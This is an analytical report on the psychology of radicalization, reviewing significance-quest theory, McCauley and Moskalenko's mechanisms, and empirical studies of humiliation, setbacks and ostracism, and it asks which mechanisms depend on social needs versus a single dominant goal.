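# Which mechanisms of radicalization depend on human social needs and which follow from having one dominant goal

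## How radicalization theories explain extremism, and how to sort their mechanisms

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support or use extreme means, here mainly violence, for a cause. The word spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American security officials wanted a name for what happens to people before they turn to terrorism. By then, two older explanations, mental illness and poverty, had lost ground. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) recount in *Understanding Political Radicalization* that the terrorism researcher Martha Crenshaw had pointed out in 1981 that mental illness is no more common among terrorists than among other people of similar background, and that many terrorists of the 1970s came from middle-class and professional homes.

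If neither madness nor poverty explains much, ordinary motives have to explain more. Psychologists have looked for them partly in social needs, defined as motives whose satisfaction depends on one's standing or ties with others, such as the need for respect, status or belonging. They have also looked at goal structure, meaning which goals a person has, how the person ranks them, and which means the person links to each. A dominant goal is one that overrides an agent's other goals when they conflict, and some of what seems peculiar about extremists may occur in any agent that has one. Most theorists use both ideas at once. This is reasonable for explaining terrorists, who all have social needs, but it leaves open which parts of the explanation would still hold for an agent that had the dominant goal and didn't care about respect or company.

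### Extreme opinion, extreme action and the terms in use

Some definitions of radicalization already assume a group. *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) defines it as changes in beliefs, feelings and behavior that increasingly justify violence between groups and demand sacrifice for one's own group. Under this definition, an agent with no group of its own could not radicalize, whatever it did. The broader definition at the top of this section leaves open whether a group is necessary.

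*To the Fringe and Back* (Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, 2017) defines extremism as willful deviation from the norms of conduct in a given setting, without mentioning groups in conflict. This excludes a foreigner who follows unfamiliar customs and someone whose disability prevents them from doing what most people do. Violent extremism is the special case in which the deviation is violence for a cause. Oddly, the definition depends on what everyone else is doing, so the same act can be extreme in peacetime and normal in a war. *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* (Kruglanski, 2018) instead defines extremism by its intensity, as a state in which one need crowds out the others. That state is usually rare, but on this account most of a population can be in it at once, as when a society mobilizes for war.

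Supporting violence is also different from committing it. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about the cause, through sympathizers and people who justify violence, to people who feel a personal duty to take part in it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high position in one is a poor predictor of position in the other. In the polls they use, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. They estimate that perhaps hundreds of jihadists had acted, and therefore that 99 percent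 of people with radical ideas never act. This figure is rough, because answering a survey takes little commitment and the count of actors is close to a guess, but the distinction would matter even if the figure were off by a wide margin.

Some people also join violent groups without holding the group's ideas, out of love, revenge or a wish to escape their problems. The US Department of Homeland Security's definition of violent extremists, "individuals who support or commit ideologically-motivated violence to further political ends", groups supporters with perpetrators and excludes anyone with a simple motive such as revenge.

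This is a reason for caution in explaining extremism by dominant goals. A person may rank a cause above everything else on a questionnaire and still do nothing for it, either because the goal doesn't override the others or because the person lacks the means or opportunity. Humam al-Balawi wrote violent jihadist material online for months, but he attacked a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, only after Jordanian intelligence had sent him to Pakistan.

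Kruglanski distinguishes needs, goals and means. A basic need is something people must satisfy to be well. A goal is what a behavior aims at, and he holds that every goal ultimately derives from some basic need. The means to a goal depend on the situation, so a hungry person may book a table, cook at home or pick a coconut. When he and two colleagues interviewed German neo-Nazis about what had drawn them to the movement, significance (roughly, the wish to matter) came up in fewer than half the cases, while the ideology or the support it had among people they knew came up in nearly 80 percent. Kruglanski thinks the ideology is a means to significance that people mistake for their real goal. He may be right, but the same answers fit a simpler reading, in which the ideology was the goal. In either case, one can describe what an agent wants most without saying which need lies behind it, and the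 sorting below relies on that.

### How one need comes to dominate

Kruglanski and his co-authors explain violent extremism in two layers. The general layer is meant to cover every kind of extremism. It starts from balance, the state in which each of a person's basic needs limits what the person will do to satisfy the others. For example, someone may want the admiration that heroism in battle would bring, but fear of death keeps them from seeking it that way. Since people share the same basic needs, these limits keep most of them within a fairly narrow range of behavior, which counts as moderate.

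Motivational imbalance is a state in which one need dominates and the limits set by other needs relax. A person in this state still has all the old means to the goal, plus those previously ruled out because they sacrificed too much health, safety or affection. Extreme hunger, for example, makes spoiled food an option. Imbalance therefore permits an extreme act, but something else has to explain why the person chooses it over the other available means.

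Kruglanski argues that other needs stop limiting behavior because attention is finite, so focusing on one goal takes attention away from the rest. Distraction doesn't work for long when the neglected concern is a basic need, because a hungry person eventually notices the hunger and then has to actively suppress the thought. Psychologists call the inhibition of competing goals "goal shielding" and have measured it in laboratories with far less extreme goals than martyrdom.

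Suppressing other needs takes effort, which would explain why extremism is rare and why people tend to leave it. Members of violent far-right groups stay about ten years on average, according to a study that Kruglanski cites, and case studies describe militants in their thirties who begin to miss a career, a family and a safe place to live. If he is right, human needs also lead people out of extremism. An agent without those needs might lack some of the motives that draw people in, but it would also lack the discomfort that makes them leave.

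Imbalance comes in degrees. Someone who gives money to charity still has room for a career and a private life, unlike someone who devotes their whole life to the poor. Kruglanski and colleagues add that imbalance determines only a person's readiness to go to extremes, and that how far they get depends on their ability. For example, a person with a passion for a dangerous sport but no talent for it may become an obsessive fan instead.

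Nothing in this sequence mentions respect or belonging. *On the psychology of extremism* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues, 2020) applies it to extreme diets, sports, infatuations and addictions as well as to violence, and *The Call of the Wild* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz, 2021) extends the claim to extreme humanitarian work. Both papers refer to "a given need" without specifying which one. Kruglanski also finds the pattern in fruit flies, which accept more bitter contaminants in their food as they get hungrier, while their taste neurons grow more sensitive to sweetness and less sensitive to bitterness. This is decent evidence that one need can loosen the limits set by another with no social need involved, but weak evidence about suicide bombers, because a shift in taste neurons may have little in common with suppressing thoughts about one's own death beyond that general pattern.

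*Living on the Edge* (Moskalenko and Kruglanski, 2025) treats the search for significance as central to most social forms of extremism, including those of athletes and workaholics. Its main comparison is between Gandhi and Osama bin Laden, who both came from privileged families, spent time isolated when young and gave up comfort for a single cause. But if the athlete wants to matter just as the terrorist does, the athlete's case does not show that the mechanism works with some other need. Extreme dieting may also serve a social need, since the 2017 article suggests that people may do it to attract a partner. Hunger and drug addiction are better evidence that the need can vary. A theory could be right about which need usually dominates in humans but wrong about what happens once any need dominates, or the reverse.

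### Significance, narrative and network

In the special layer, which covers violence, the dominant need is the quest for significance, the desire to matter and to merit respect. A loss of significance can arouse this desire, as when someone is humiliated personally or as a member of a despised group. An opportunity to gain significance, such as the prospect of dying a hero, can also arouse it. Surveys and experiments give this link some support. But the desire to matter doesn't lead specifically to violence, since people also satisfy it through science, business, missionary work and mountaineering. Kruglanski and colleagues therefore add a narrative and a network to explain why some people turn to violence.

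The narrative is the story that connects violence with the goal. It sets an aim so grand that ordinary losses seem unimportant, and it presents violence as a legitimate way to reach that aim. It also names culprits and often portrays them as less than human, which removes the sympathy that would otherwise hold people back. In this report's terms, a narrative consists of beliefs about what is worth having, which means will work and who is to blame.

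The network consists of people whose opinion the person respects, and it influences the person in two ways. Their agreement serves as evidence that the narrative is true, which is called informational influence. They also give approval and status to those who act on the narrative, which is called normative influence. Only normative influence requires that the person want approval, since informational influence would work on anyone who thought the others were well informed, including someone who disliked them.

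People can radicalize without a network. Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent letter bombs to people he associated with technological progress, worked out his justification alone, and so did Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Kruglanski and colleagues suggest that such people trust their own judgment enough not to need anyone else's confirmation.

McCauley and Moskalenko object that the significance account is too general. They do not see how it differs from relative deprivation theory, an older view that people grow angry and aggressive when their status is lower than they think it should be. They have a point, because Kruglanski counts revenge, devotion to a leader and the rewards of paradise as routes to significance. He even counts a fighter's salary, because it lets the fighter support his family and earn their gratitude. It is hard to think of a motive that would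 count against a theory this broad. Defining significance so broadly would also make it impossible to sort the mechanisms, since removing the need for significance would remove every goal. This report therefore uses "significance" in its narrow sense and treats revenge and money as separate goals.

### Twelve proposed mechanisms

McCauley and Moskalenko doubt that any single theory will explain every path to terrorism. Their 2008 article lists twelve mechanisms, grouped by whether they act on individuals, small groups or a mass public.

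| Level | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal victimization | A person seeks revenge for harm to self or family |
| Individual | Political grievance | A person reacts to political events, sometimes acting alone |
| Individual | Slippery slope | Each small step gives a reason for the next |
| Individual | Power of love | Friends, partners or relatives draw a person into a group |
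| Group | Extremity shift | Discussion moves like-minded people further the way they already leaned |
| Group | Isolation and threat | Members who have only each other come to accept the group's morality as their own |
| Group | Competition for support | Rival groups try to outdo each other before the same sympathizers |
| Group | Condensation | State repression drives away the less committed, and the rest escalate |
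| Group | Fissioning | Conflict inside a group splits it into hostile factions |
| Mass | Jujitsu politics | An attack provokes an overreaction that mobilizes sympathizers |
| Mass | Hate | Long conflict leads people to see the enemy as bad by nature |
| Mass | Martyrdom | A death for the cause makes the cause more credible |

McCauley and Moskalenko regard none of these mechanisms as sufficient, and they report finding several at work in every individual history they know. The list has since changed slightly. Their *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026) includes "unfreezing", a loss of social ties that opens a person to new ideas and new comrades, and no longer mentions fissioning.

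McCauley and Moskalenko describe ten of the original twelve mechanisms as reactions to what other people do, in a setting where people identify with a group and see it under threat. The exceptions are the slippery slope and extremity shift. An agent without social needs could still be subject to some of the other ten, because it can react to a rival without wanting respect from the rival or anyone else. During the second Palestinian uprising, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine took up suicide attacks, despite its materialist, Marxist outlook, when it was starting to look irrelevant beside its competitors. A group that valued supporters only as a source of recruits and money would have had the same reason to do it.

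### The removal test

A better way to sort the list is to ask whether each mechanism would still work if the social need were removed and the dominant goal, beliefs and abilities stayed the same. This removal test is a thought experiment, because no one can remove a person's social needs, and its answer is only as reliable as the evidence about how the mechanism works.

A social need can trigger radicalization, be the dominant goal, or be necessary for a step in the mechanism. A need that acts as a trigger may no longer matter once the process has started. If the need is the dominant goal, removing it would leave nothing to test, so the fair test is to replace it with another goal of equal rank and see whether the rest of the process follows. The mechanism itself depends on a social need only if one of its steps fails without that need.

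Suppose police officers slap and mock a young man in front of his neighbors. For weeks he thinks of little else. He joins an armed group, and after some months his friends notice that he volunteers for jobs that people don't come back from. He has also stopped taking his heart medicine and crosses busy roads without looking.

The humiliation is a trigger, and it worked because he wanted respect. His dominant goal, to win back his standing, is also a social need. The neglect of his own safety is a separate step, which Kruglanski explains by saying that focusing on significance takes attention away from comfort and safety. A hypothetical second recruit has never been humiliated and doesn't care what people think of him. He wants above all to stop a dam that will flood a valley, and he too thinks of little else. If his attention is limited in the same way, he should also grow careless about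 his safety. On this explanation, the neglect of safety passes the test, even though the first man's story began with an insult.

It fails under another explanation. The first recruit may be as frightened as anyone, but his comrades despise cowards and he cannot bear their contempt. His wish for approval would then overcome the fear each time, and without that wish he would go back to being careful. The two cases look alike from outside, so to tell them apart one would have to watch what he does when no comrade could ever find out.

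The version that passes also depends on more than a dominant goal. The second recruit ranks stopping the dam above his life, so even with unlimited attention he would accept a deadly risk that helped to stop it. But he would have no reason to stop taking his medicine. The ranking is enough to explain calculated risks, but risks that do nothing for the cause suggest a failure of attention.

The mechanisms behind extremity shift can also be sorted by whether they depend on social needs. Psychologists have two explanations for the shift, and McCauley and Moskalenko think the experiments require both. One is that people hear new arguments in discussion, mostly for the side they already favored, and find them persuasive. This doesn't depend on a social need. The other is that people admire members who hold the favored view more strongly than average, and nobody wants to be below average. This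 competition for admiration clearly does depend on a social need. As evidence for it, McCauley and Moskalenko cite experiments in which people shifted after learning only what others thought, not why. That evidence isn't decisive, because other people's opinions are also information, and someone with no interest in status might reasonably move toward them.

It also matters whose social need is removed. Jujitsu politics, in which a group provokes the state into striking people, works only if a large public identifies with those people. The strategist who plans the provocation needs only a goal and a correct belief about how others will react.

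Not all mechanisms fit neatly under either social needs or a dominant goal. Competition for support requires rivals, and the narrative requires beliefs that connect violence with the goal. The slippery slope may fit neither category. McCauley and Moskalenko illustrate it with a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner. After the experimenter left the room, a supposed fellow teacher proposed raising the voltage by 15 volts after each mistake. One volunteer in five went all the way to 450 volts. In McCauley and Moskalenko's explanation, refusing the next shock would have meant admitting that the last one was wrong, and people like to think well of themselves. That motive does not obviously depend on anyone else's regard, and nothing suggests that these volunteers had a dominant goal.

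Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents whose final goals differ widely have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or continuing to exist. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an intermediate goal because it helps achieve a final one.

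## Humiliation and the wish for status

Psychologists have worked out the wish for respect in more detail than any other social need that might drive violent extremism. Kruglanski and colleagues propose that an insult, a failure or an attack on one's group makes a person feel that they matter less, and that the wish to matter again grows until violence looks like a way to satisfy it.

The loss that starts radicalization can have nothing to do with politics. Some Palestinian women volunteered for suicide missions after infertility, disfigurement, divorce or an accusation of adultery had disgraced them at home. The Chechen "black widows" had also suffered a personal loss, but in their case the enemy, Russian forces, had taken people they loved. A loss can also be collective. Hostility toward Muslims in general may demean a Muslim immigrant in Europe whom nobody has personally insulted.

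A person can also begin to radicalize before losing anything. Someone who expects humiliation may use violence to deter it, and someone with no grievance may see a chance to become a hero or a martyr. This makes the theory harder to test. If loss is the trigger, violent extremists should have had more setbacks than comparable people, but counting setbacks would miss the cause if a chance of glory is enough to draw people from comfortable and respected lives.

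On this account, violence is appealing because it is the most direct form of power. It can turn an admired person into a helpless victim, and animals settle rank by fighting. When someone else seems to be at fault for the loss, hurting them also seems just.

### Setbacks among American extremists

Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016), in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, tested the link between loss and violence on 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States. Their data came from court documents, newspaper accounts and other published sources. Everyone in the sample had broken the law for a cause or had ties to an extremist organization. About 62 percent had taken part in violence or a violent plot, while the others had done things like laundering money or evading taxes. The study compares violent extremists with nonviolent ones and has no control group of ordinary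 people, so it can't show whether loss turns anyone into an extremist.

Jasko and colleagues combined employment, work history and social class into an index of economic failure that runs from 0 to 1. The odds of violence, meaning the number of violent extremists divided by the number of nonviolent ones, were 4.32 times as high at the top of the index as at the bottom. After adjustment for radical friends and relatives, age, education, criminal record and other background factors, this odds ratio fell to 2.81. If half of the people at the bottom were violent, that ratio would imply about 74 percent at the top. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is roughly 1.1 to 7.2, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. People who had trouble with both romantic relationships and friendships had 3.45 times the adjusted odds of violence of people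 who had trouble with neither.

The gaps in the data are a serious problem. Six of the eleven measures of loss were missing more than 80 percent of their entries, and Jasko and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The other five were missing between 55 and 76 percent. The researchers filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which generates many complete versions of the data with plausible values and averages the results. They got the same pattern when they counted every gap as the absence of a problem. But reporters probably look harder into a bomber's private life than a tax evader's. If so, violent people would seem to have had more troubles because more is known about them, and counting gaps as absences would make that bias worse.

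Loss of social standing, one of the six omitted measures, comes closest to what the theory is about. Among the 205 people with any information on it, its correlation with violence was 0.07, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This was not statistically significant, and neither was the correlation of −0.13 for expulsion from a group. Samples this small can't rule out a modest effect, but the support for the theory comes from unemployment, poverty and failed relationships, whose links to violence can also be explained in other ways. For example, a person with no job and no partner has less to lose by going to prison, whether or not they feel disrespected.

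Even complete records would leave the order of events uncertain. Extremists may lose jobs and friends because of their extremism. An impulsive temper could both wreck a marriage and lead to violence. Members of a movement who look back on their lives may have learned from it to see ordinary disappointments as humiliations.

### Humiliation in the laboratory

Experiments can partly settle whether humiliation comes before extreme views. Webber, Babush and colleagues (2018) proposed in *The road to extremism* that humiliation leads to extreme views by increasing the need for closure, which is the desire for a definite answer, almost any answer, over continued uncertainty. In their account, humiliation conflicts with the good opinion people want to have of themselves and leaves them unsure who they are. They then look for certainty, which extremist ideologies offer along with simple instructions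 for regaining respect.

In *Living on the Edge*, Webber and colleagues surveyed political extremists imprisoned in the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Those who reported a greater loss of significance also had a greater need for closure, and both were associated with more extreme political attitudes. The researchers then ran two experiments with Americans, in which some participants recalled and reflected on a time they had been humiliated. These participants reported a greater need for closure than the others.

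The experimenters decided who would think about a humiliation, so the greater need for closure can't have caused the humiliation. It is less certain that need for closure then changes political views, because the experimenters measured it but didn't vary it. Something else that humiliation stirs up, such as anger, could explain any change in those views. The views were also measured by questionnaire, in people who were not considering violence.

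### Pooled estimates

Meta-analyses give a better idea of how large these effects are. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies of radical attitudes, intentions and behavior in 20 wealthy, mostly Western countries. Most of the more than 100 risk and protective factors it examined had small or very small correlations with radicalization. Sociodemographic factors tended to have the smallest correlations, experiences and attitudes somewhat larger ones, and psychological traits and predictors of ordinary crime the largest. A sense of injustice would presumably fall in the middle group. Wolfowicz and colleagues concluded that even the factors in that group are too weak for programs that target them to reduce the risk much.

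Their review also reports a comparison of Palestinian terrorists with the general population, in which 90 percent of the terrorists had full-time jobs, against 60 percent of the population. This suggests that failure at work is a poor general explanation of why people become terrorists. It doesn't contradict the American study, because unemployment could distinguish violent extremists from nonviolent ones without distinguishing extremists from everyone else.

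Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, combined 248 estimates of the link between needs and extremism, from 75 samples with 30,082 participants. The overall correlation was only 0.02 because the estimates mixed two measures that had opposite results. Some researchers had asked whether a need was satisfied, for example whether people felt respected, and more satisfaction went with slightly less extremism. Others had asked how much people wanted that need met, and more desire went with more extremism.

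*Predictors of Political Violence Outcomes among Young People* (Jahnke, Abad Borger and Beelmann, 2022) pools studies of adolescents and young adults from 23 countries. One predictor it examines is group relative deprivation, which Obaidi and Kunst (2025) define as the perception that one's group is unfairly deprived of material or symbolic goods compared with other groups. Because this is a perception, members of privileged groups can have it too. The paper also examines perceived threats to a group's safety, power or resources, which psychologists call "realistic", and to its values or way of life, which they call "symbolic".

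| What the studies measured | Pooled correlation with extremism or political violence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of psychological needs | −0.09 | Wood and Hales |
| Desire for psychological needs | 0.21 | Wood and Hales |
| Need for reputation, satisfaction and desire combined | 0.08 (not significant) | Wood and Hales |
| Group relative deprivation | 0.19 | Jahnke and colleagues |
| Symbolic threat | 0.28 | Jahnke and colleagues |
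| Realistic threat | 0.30 | Jahnke and colleagues |

A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in extremism, and one of −0.09 for less than 1 percent. Wood and Hales looked at reputation alone and separated how respected people felt from how much they wanted respect. As significance theory predicts, people who felt less respected were somewhat more extreme, and so were people who wanted respect more. The evidence for the second result was much stronger, which suggests that a strong desire for respect may matter more than a lack of it.

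These estimates provide little evidence about violence itself. Only 2 of the 248 in Wood and Hales's analysis measured behavior, and both counted the people an attacker had killed. Jahnke and colleagues pooled 422 estimates, all measured at a single point in time, and found only seven studies that had followed young people over a longer period. The samples also come from a narrow range of countries. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, a comparison across 40 countries, points out that 83 percent of the samples in the earlier review of wealthy countries came from Europe or the United States, and that the review left out the Middle East and North Africa, where extremist violence is far more common.

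Personal and collective grievances also seem to have different effects. *Egoistic and fraternalistic relative deprivation* starts from a meta-analytic finding that being worse off oneself and belonging to a worse-off group do not contribute equally to support for political violence. The paper examines whether blame explains the difference, since people need to hold someone responsible before they have a target.

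### When humiliation leads to inaction

One of the few direct tests outside the wealthy democracies had the opposite result. In *Humiliation and the Inertia Effect*, Ginges and Atran (2008) report surveys of Palestinians, whose suicide attacks commentators had often attributed to humiliation. In late 2005, interviewers asked 1,264 Muslim adults in the West Bank which emotions came to mind when they thought about seven aspects of the Israeli occupation, such as checkpoint lines or home demolitions. Respondents chose a first and a second emotion from a list of fifteen. They used the same list to describe how they felt on hearing of a suicide attack, and half named joy first.

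Respondents who often chose humiliation had about 0.6 times the odds of naming joy first that other respondents had, and they were less inclined to think that Islam supports such attacks. They did not reliably differ from other respondents in their pride in the attacks or their belief that Islam permits them.

Ginges and Atran then ran an experiment with 720 students on 14 campuses, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the groups whose student members had carried out most of the suicide attacks. Half of the students answered a question about checkpoints before one about suicide attacks, and the other half answered it after. Among students who found checkpoints humiliating, answering the checkpoint question first cut the odds of reporting joy at suicide attacks by about 41%. The order made no difference among the other students. Ginges and Atran call this an inertia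 effect, because humiliation is a loss of power and people who feel powerless tend to do nothing.

Each person could choose only two emotions from a list that also included anger, insult, oppression and revenge, so someone who didn't choose humiliation may well have chosen one of these. The survey therefore mostly compares people who felt humiliated with people who felt angry or oppressed, and it would not be surprising if the angry people were happier about attacks on the enemy. This limitation leaves open whether humiliated people support violence more than people without strong feelings do, but it isn't evidence that humiliation itself leads to violence.

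Ginges and Atran offer two ways to reconcile their results with the many militants who say that humiliation drove them. Militants may see people they identify with being humiliated and take it as an insult or a threat, without feeling humiliated themselves. They would then react with outrage instead of the inertia that humiliation produces. This fits laboratory findings they cite, in which insults provoke aggression mainly in narcissistic people, who are the least likely to take an insult to heart. Alternatively, humiliation may make people passive until a leader or an ideology restores their sense of power, and they then avenge their humiliation.

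Some researchers suspect that militants are wrong about their own motives. Kruglanski suspects the same of the neo-Nazis who told him they had joined for the ideology, but in his view the real motive was a wish for significance. Researchers on both sides discount what extremists say when it doesn't fit their theories, which is a good reason to give interviews little weight here.

A defender of the significance theory could reply that the theory never treated loss as enough, because a person also needs a narrative that justifies violence and a network that supports it. This reply is less convincing for Palestinian students in 2006 than it would be in most places, because half of the sample identified with organizations that supplied both. A better defense may be that lacking respect is different from wanting it. Someone who feels humiliated and has given up on regaining status has suffered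 the loss without starting the quest for significance, and Ginges and Atran measured only the feeling of humiliation.

### How much "significance" covers

That last reply also shows why critics call the theory too flexible. If humiliation leads to violence, the quest for significance explains it, and if humiliation leads to passivity, the explanation is that the quest never started. The broad definitions of the need add to the problem. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues (2018), in *The Making of Violent Extremists*, describe it as the desire to matter, to "be someone" and to have meaning in one's life. Kruglanski elsewhere includes respect from oneself as well as from others. A person can have some of these without the others. A hermit may find his life full of meaning although nobody knows his name, and a celebrity may be widely known but find little meaning in his life.

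Kruglanski and colleagues reply that honor, vengeance, religion and loyalty to a leader all correctly describe particular cases, but that a more general motive underlies them. They add that earlier psychologists had already described this motive, using terms such as esteem, achievement, meaning and control. Proposing a general motive is reasonable if it predicts something that the specific motives don't. Jasko and colleagues derive one such prediction, that very different kinds of loss should all have similar effects. Their data partly support it. Economic failure and failed relationships were both associated with violence, but the direct measure of lost standing was not.

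The theory's account of how people respond to a loss is harder to test. Jasko and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were unsure whether a peace movement accepted them gave it more money than people who felt sure. So a loss can lead to generosity or to violence, depending on the narrative and the network. The theory would be seriously weakened if researchers measured the desire for respect directly, where a violent narrative and network were available, and found that it made no difference. The pooled data instead show a modest association between the desire for respect and extremism.

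### Insults and setbacks

An insult harms people because they care about their standing. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* traces the harm of lost worth to "our social nature". An agent that didn't care what anyone thought of it could notice an insult and still have no reason to respond, so the first step of the radicalization sequence would fail. The chance of glory wouldn't motivate it either.

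A humiliating event can still be a setback for someone who doesn't care about respect. Suppose an official at a public hearing mocks the man who wants above all to stop a dam, and bars him from speaking again. The mockery doesn't bother him, but he has lost a way to influence the decision, and he may now consider sabotage. To an observer, he would look like someone who turned to sabotage because of an insult. An apology would distinguish the two, because it could placate a man with wounded pride but wouldn't placate this one unless the official also let him speak.

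Ginges and Atran ran something close to this test. They asked the Palestinian students about a peace deal that required them to recognize the legitimacy of the Jewish state. Adding money to the deal changed neither how humiliating it felt nor how much support the students expected it to get. Adding an apology and Israeli recognition of a Palestinian state made it less humiliating and raised the expected support. Respect seems to have mattered to them beyond any material gain. The evidence isn't conclusive, since an apology is also evidence of how the other side will behave later, and even someone indifferent to respect would want to know that. In a second deal, about Jerusalem, a symbolic concession had no reliable effect.

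Relative deprivation also depends only partly on social needs. A person has to care about rank to resent another group merely for having more. But if the other group's wealth lets it block the person's goal, the person has a reason to object even without resentment. A realistic threat, which had the highest correlation in the table, gives an agent reason to act if its goal depends on what is threatened, whether or not it wants respect. Among humans, though, the threat is to a group, and most people defend their group partly out of attachment to it, so the correlation doesn't show that the motive is independent of social needs.

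Self-respect is a harder case because someone may hold themselves to a private standard and feel diminished when they fall short, even if nobody else will ever know. That motive isn't social in the sense used here. An agent with such a standard could lose significance in its own eyes and try to regain it, so this form of the quest for significance would pass the removal test. But a public insult would trigger it only if the agent took the insult as evidence that it had fallen short.

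The need for closure depends less on respect, because clear instructions are useful to anyone who has to act without knowing which plan will work. In Webber and colleagues' account, however, the uncertainty comes from humiliation, so an agent that nobody can humiliate would have to become uncertain in some other way.

In the theory, humiliation explains how one concern comes to outweigh the others. An agent with no need for respect and a dominant goal from the start would not need that step, so its only trigger would be a situation in which harmful means looked effective.

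### Status as an end and as a means

People want status for its own sake, but it is also useful. An admired commander finds it easier to recruit fighters and raise money, and fewer enemies dare to rob a man with a reputation for hitting back. Kruglanski and colleagues mention deterrence as one of the attractions of violence, since retaliating now may prevent humiliations later. They treat deterrence as part of the quest for significance, but it works just as well for someone who wants to protect a herd of cattle and doesn't care about being respected.

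Jasko and colleagues make a similar distinction between two reasons that extreme means appeal to people. The first is that extreme means may seem more effective than peaceful ones, a reason that requires only a goal and a belief about what works. The second is that they prove a person's commitment beyond doubt. Someone who longs to be seen as devoted has a social motive to give that proof, but an agent without that longing might also give it if allies shared weapons or plans only with those who had.

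Wanting status as a means and wanting it for itself lead to different behavior. An agent that wants status only as a means should retaliate for a humiliation when rivals are watching and will meet it again, and let the matter go when nobody will find out. It should readily give up status once it has an easier way to get what it wants. A person who wants status for itself will make sacrifices for it even when it can't get him anything else. Martyrdom is the clearest example, because the martyr won't be alive to use his fame. It still doesn't prove that he wanted glory for itself, since his fame may help his family or his cause.

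An agent without human social needs could still seek status as a means to its dominant goal, but the goal alone is not enough. Other agents must observe and remember what the agent does and treat it differently as a result, and the agent must predict their reactions well enough to use them.

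## Belonging, exclusion and uncertainty about the self

Wanting respect is different from wanting to belong. An admired surgeon may eat lunch alone every day, and the least important member of a family can still feel at home in it. Researchers who study radicalization often don't separate the two desires. *The abortion divide*, a study of people whose views on abortion put them in the minority in their state, uses "exclusion" and "loss of significance" interchangeably, on the assumption that exclusion causes loss of significance. That may usually be true, but a person can want company without wanting to be admired.

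Psychologists have proposed that people turn to radical groups because others have excluded them, because they are unsure who they are, or because they feel at one with the group. Groups also influence their members through approval and information.

### Exclusion

The psychologist Kipling Williams describes how people react to being ostracized, or ignored and excluded. It hurts at once and threatens their sense of belonging, their self-esteem, their sense of control and their feeling that their existence means something. They then look for a reason and try to repair the damage, either by pleasing others or by doing something others can't ignore. If these efforts keep failing, they eventually give up and become withdrawn and depressed.

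A radical group should appeal most to ostracized people while they still hope for acceptance and can't be choosy about who offers it. In Neuroscience News' *Probing the Pain of Ostracism*, the psychologist Andrew Hales compares them to hungry people, who will eat food that wouldn't normally tempt them.

Most experiments on ostracism use Cyberball, an online game in which players toss a ball to each other. Participants believe the other players are real, but a program controls them. In the exclusion condition, the others almost stop throwing the ball to the participant. *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism* (Hales and Williams, 2018) reports two experiments that used the game. In the first, a recruiter approached participants after the game on behalf of a campaign that wanted to lower tuition by blockading the campus and disrupting classes. On a scale from 1 to 10, excluded participants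 were more open to attending a meeting. In the second experiment, excluded participants were more open to joining a gang.

Hales's (2014) thesis, *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups*, began with a survey in which people who often felt ostracized were more interested in the Westboro Baptist Church, Mormonism, Scientology and Alcoholics Anonymous. This suggests that excluded people are open to demanding groups in general, including helpful ones. In a later experiment, a recruiter approached participants, and those who had been ostracized were more willing to attend an extreme group's meeting. Saying they wanted to attend also helped them recover from the exclusion. When Hales tried to replicate the experiment without any personal contact, ostracism made no difference.

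Hales concluded that excluded people respond only if they have already met a member of the group. This is plausible because a recruiter, unlike a leaflet, offers acceptance. But he proposed it after the replication had failed, and the later gang experiment worked even though it seems to have relied on a written description of a gang rather than contact with a member.

These participants were not considering violence. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) studied a more relevant population in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*. They surveyed 535 young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona and identified 267 who said they would do something extreme, such as joining a violent protest or giving money to militants, for a cause that jihadist groups promote. Of these, 38 agreed to a brain scan.

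The researchers first identified each man's sacred values, the ones he refused to give up for material benefits such as better economic conditions for his community. Such a refusal is one way a goal can take priority over others. The candidate values included strict Islamic law in Muslim countries and a ban on caricatures of Muhammad. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men's average willingness to fight and die was 4.69 for their sacred values and 3.33 for the other values.

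They then played Cyberball for about two minutes with three supposed players who had Spanish names and faces. Half of the men got the ball only twice in 30 throws, and the other half got it a third of the time. Afterwards the excluded men were more willing to fight and die for their nonsacred values. Their ratings of sacred values did not rise in the same way, although there was room on the scale, and the included men's ratings did not rise for either kind of value. The scans showed a similar pattern in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region other studies have linked to retrieving rules. This region was generally more active when the men thought about sacred values than about nonsacred ones, but the difference was smaller in the excluded group.

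Pretus and colleagues infer that exclusion partly turned ordinary values into sacred ones, but their most direct measure doesn't support this. When they offered the men trades for the six nonsacred values again, excluded men refused an average of 1.54 and included men 1.25, a difference that chance could easily produce. They had this measure for only 27 men, so they could have missed a real effect. The experiment therefore shows a change in what the men said they would do a few minutes after a game, with 19 men in each group.

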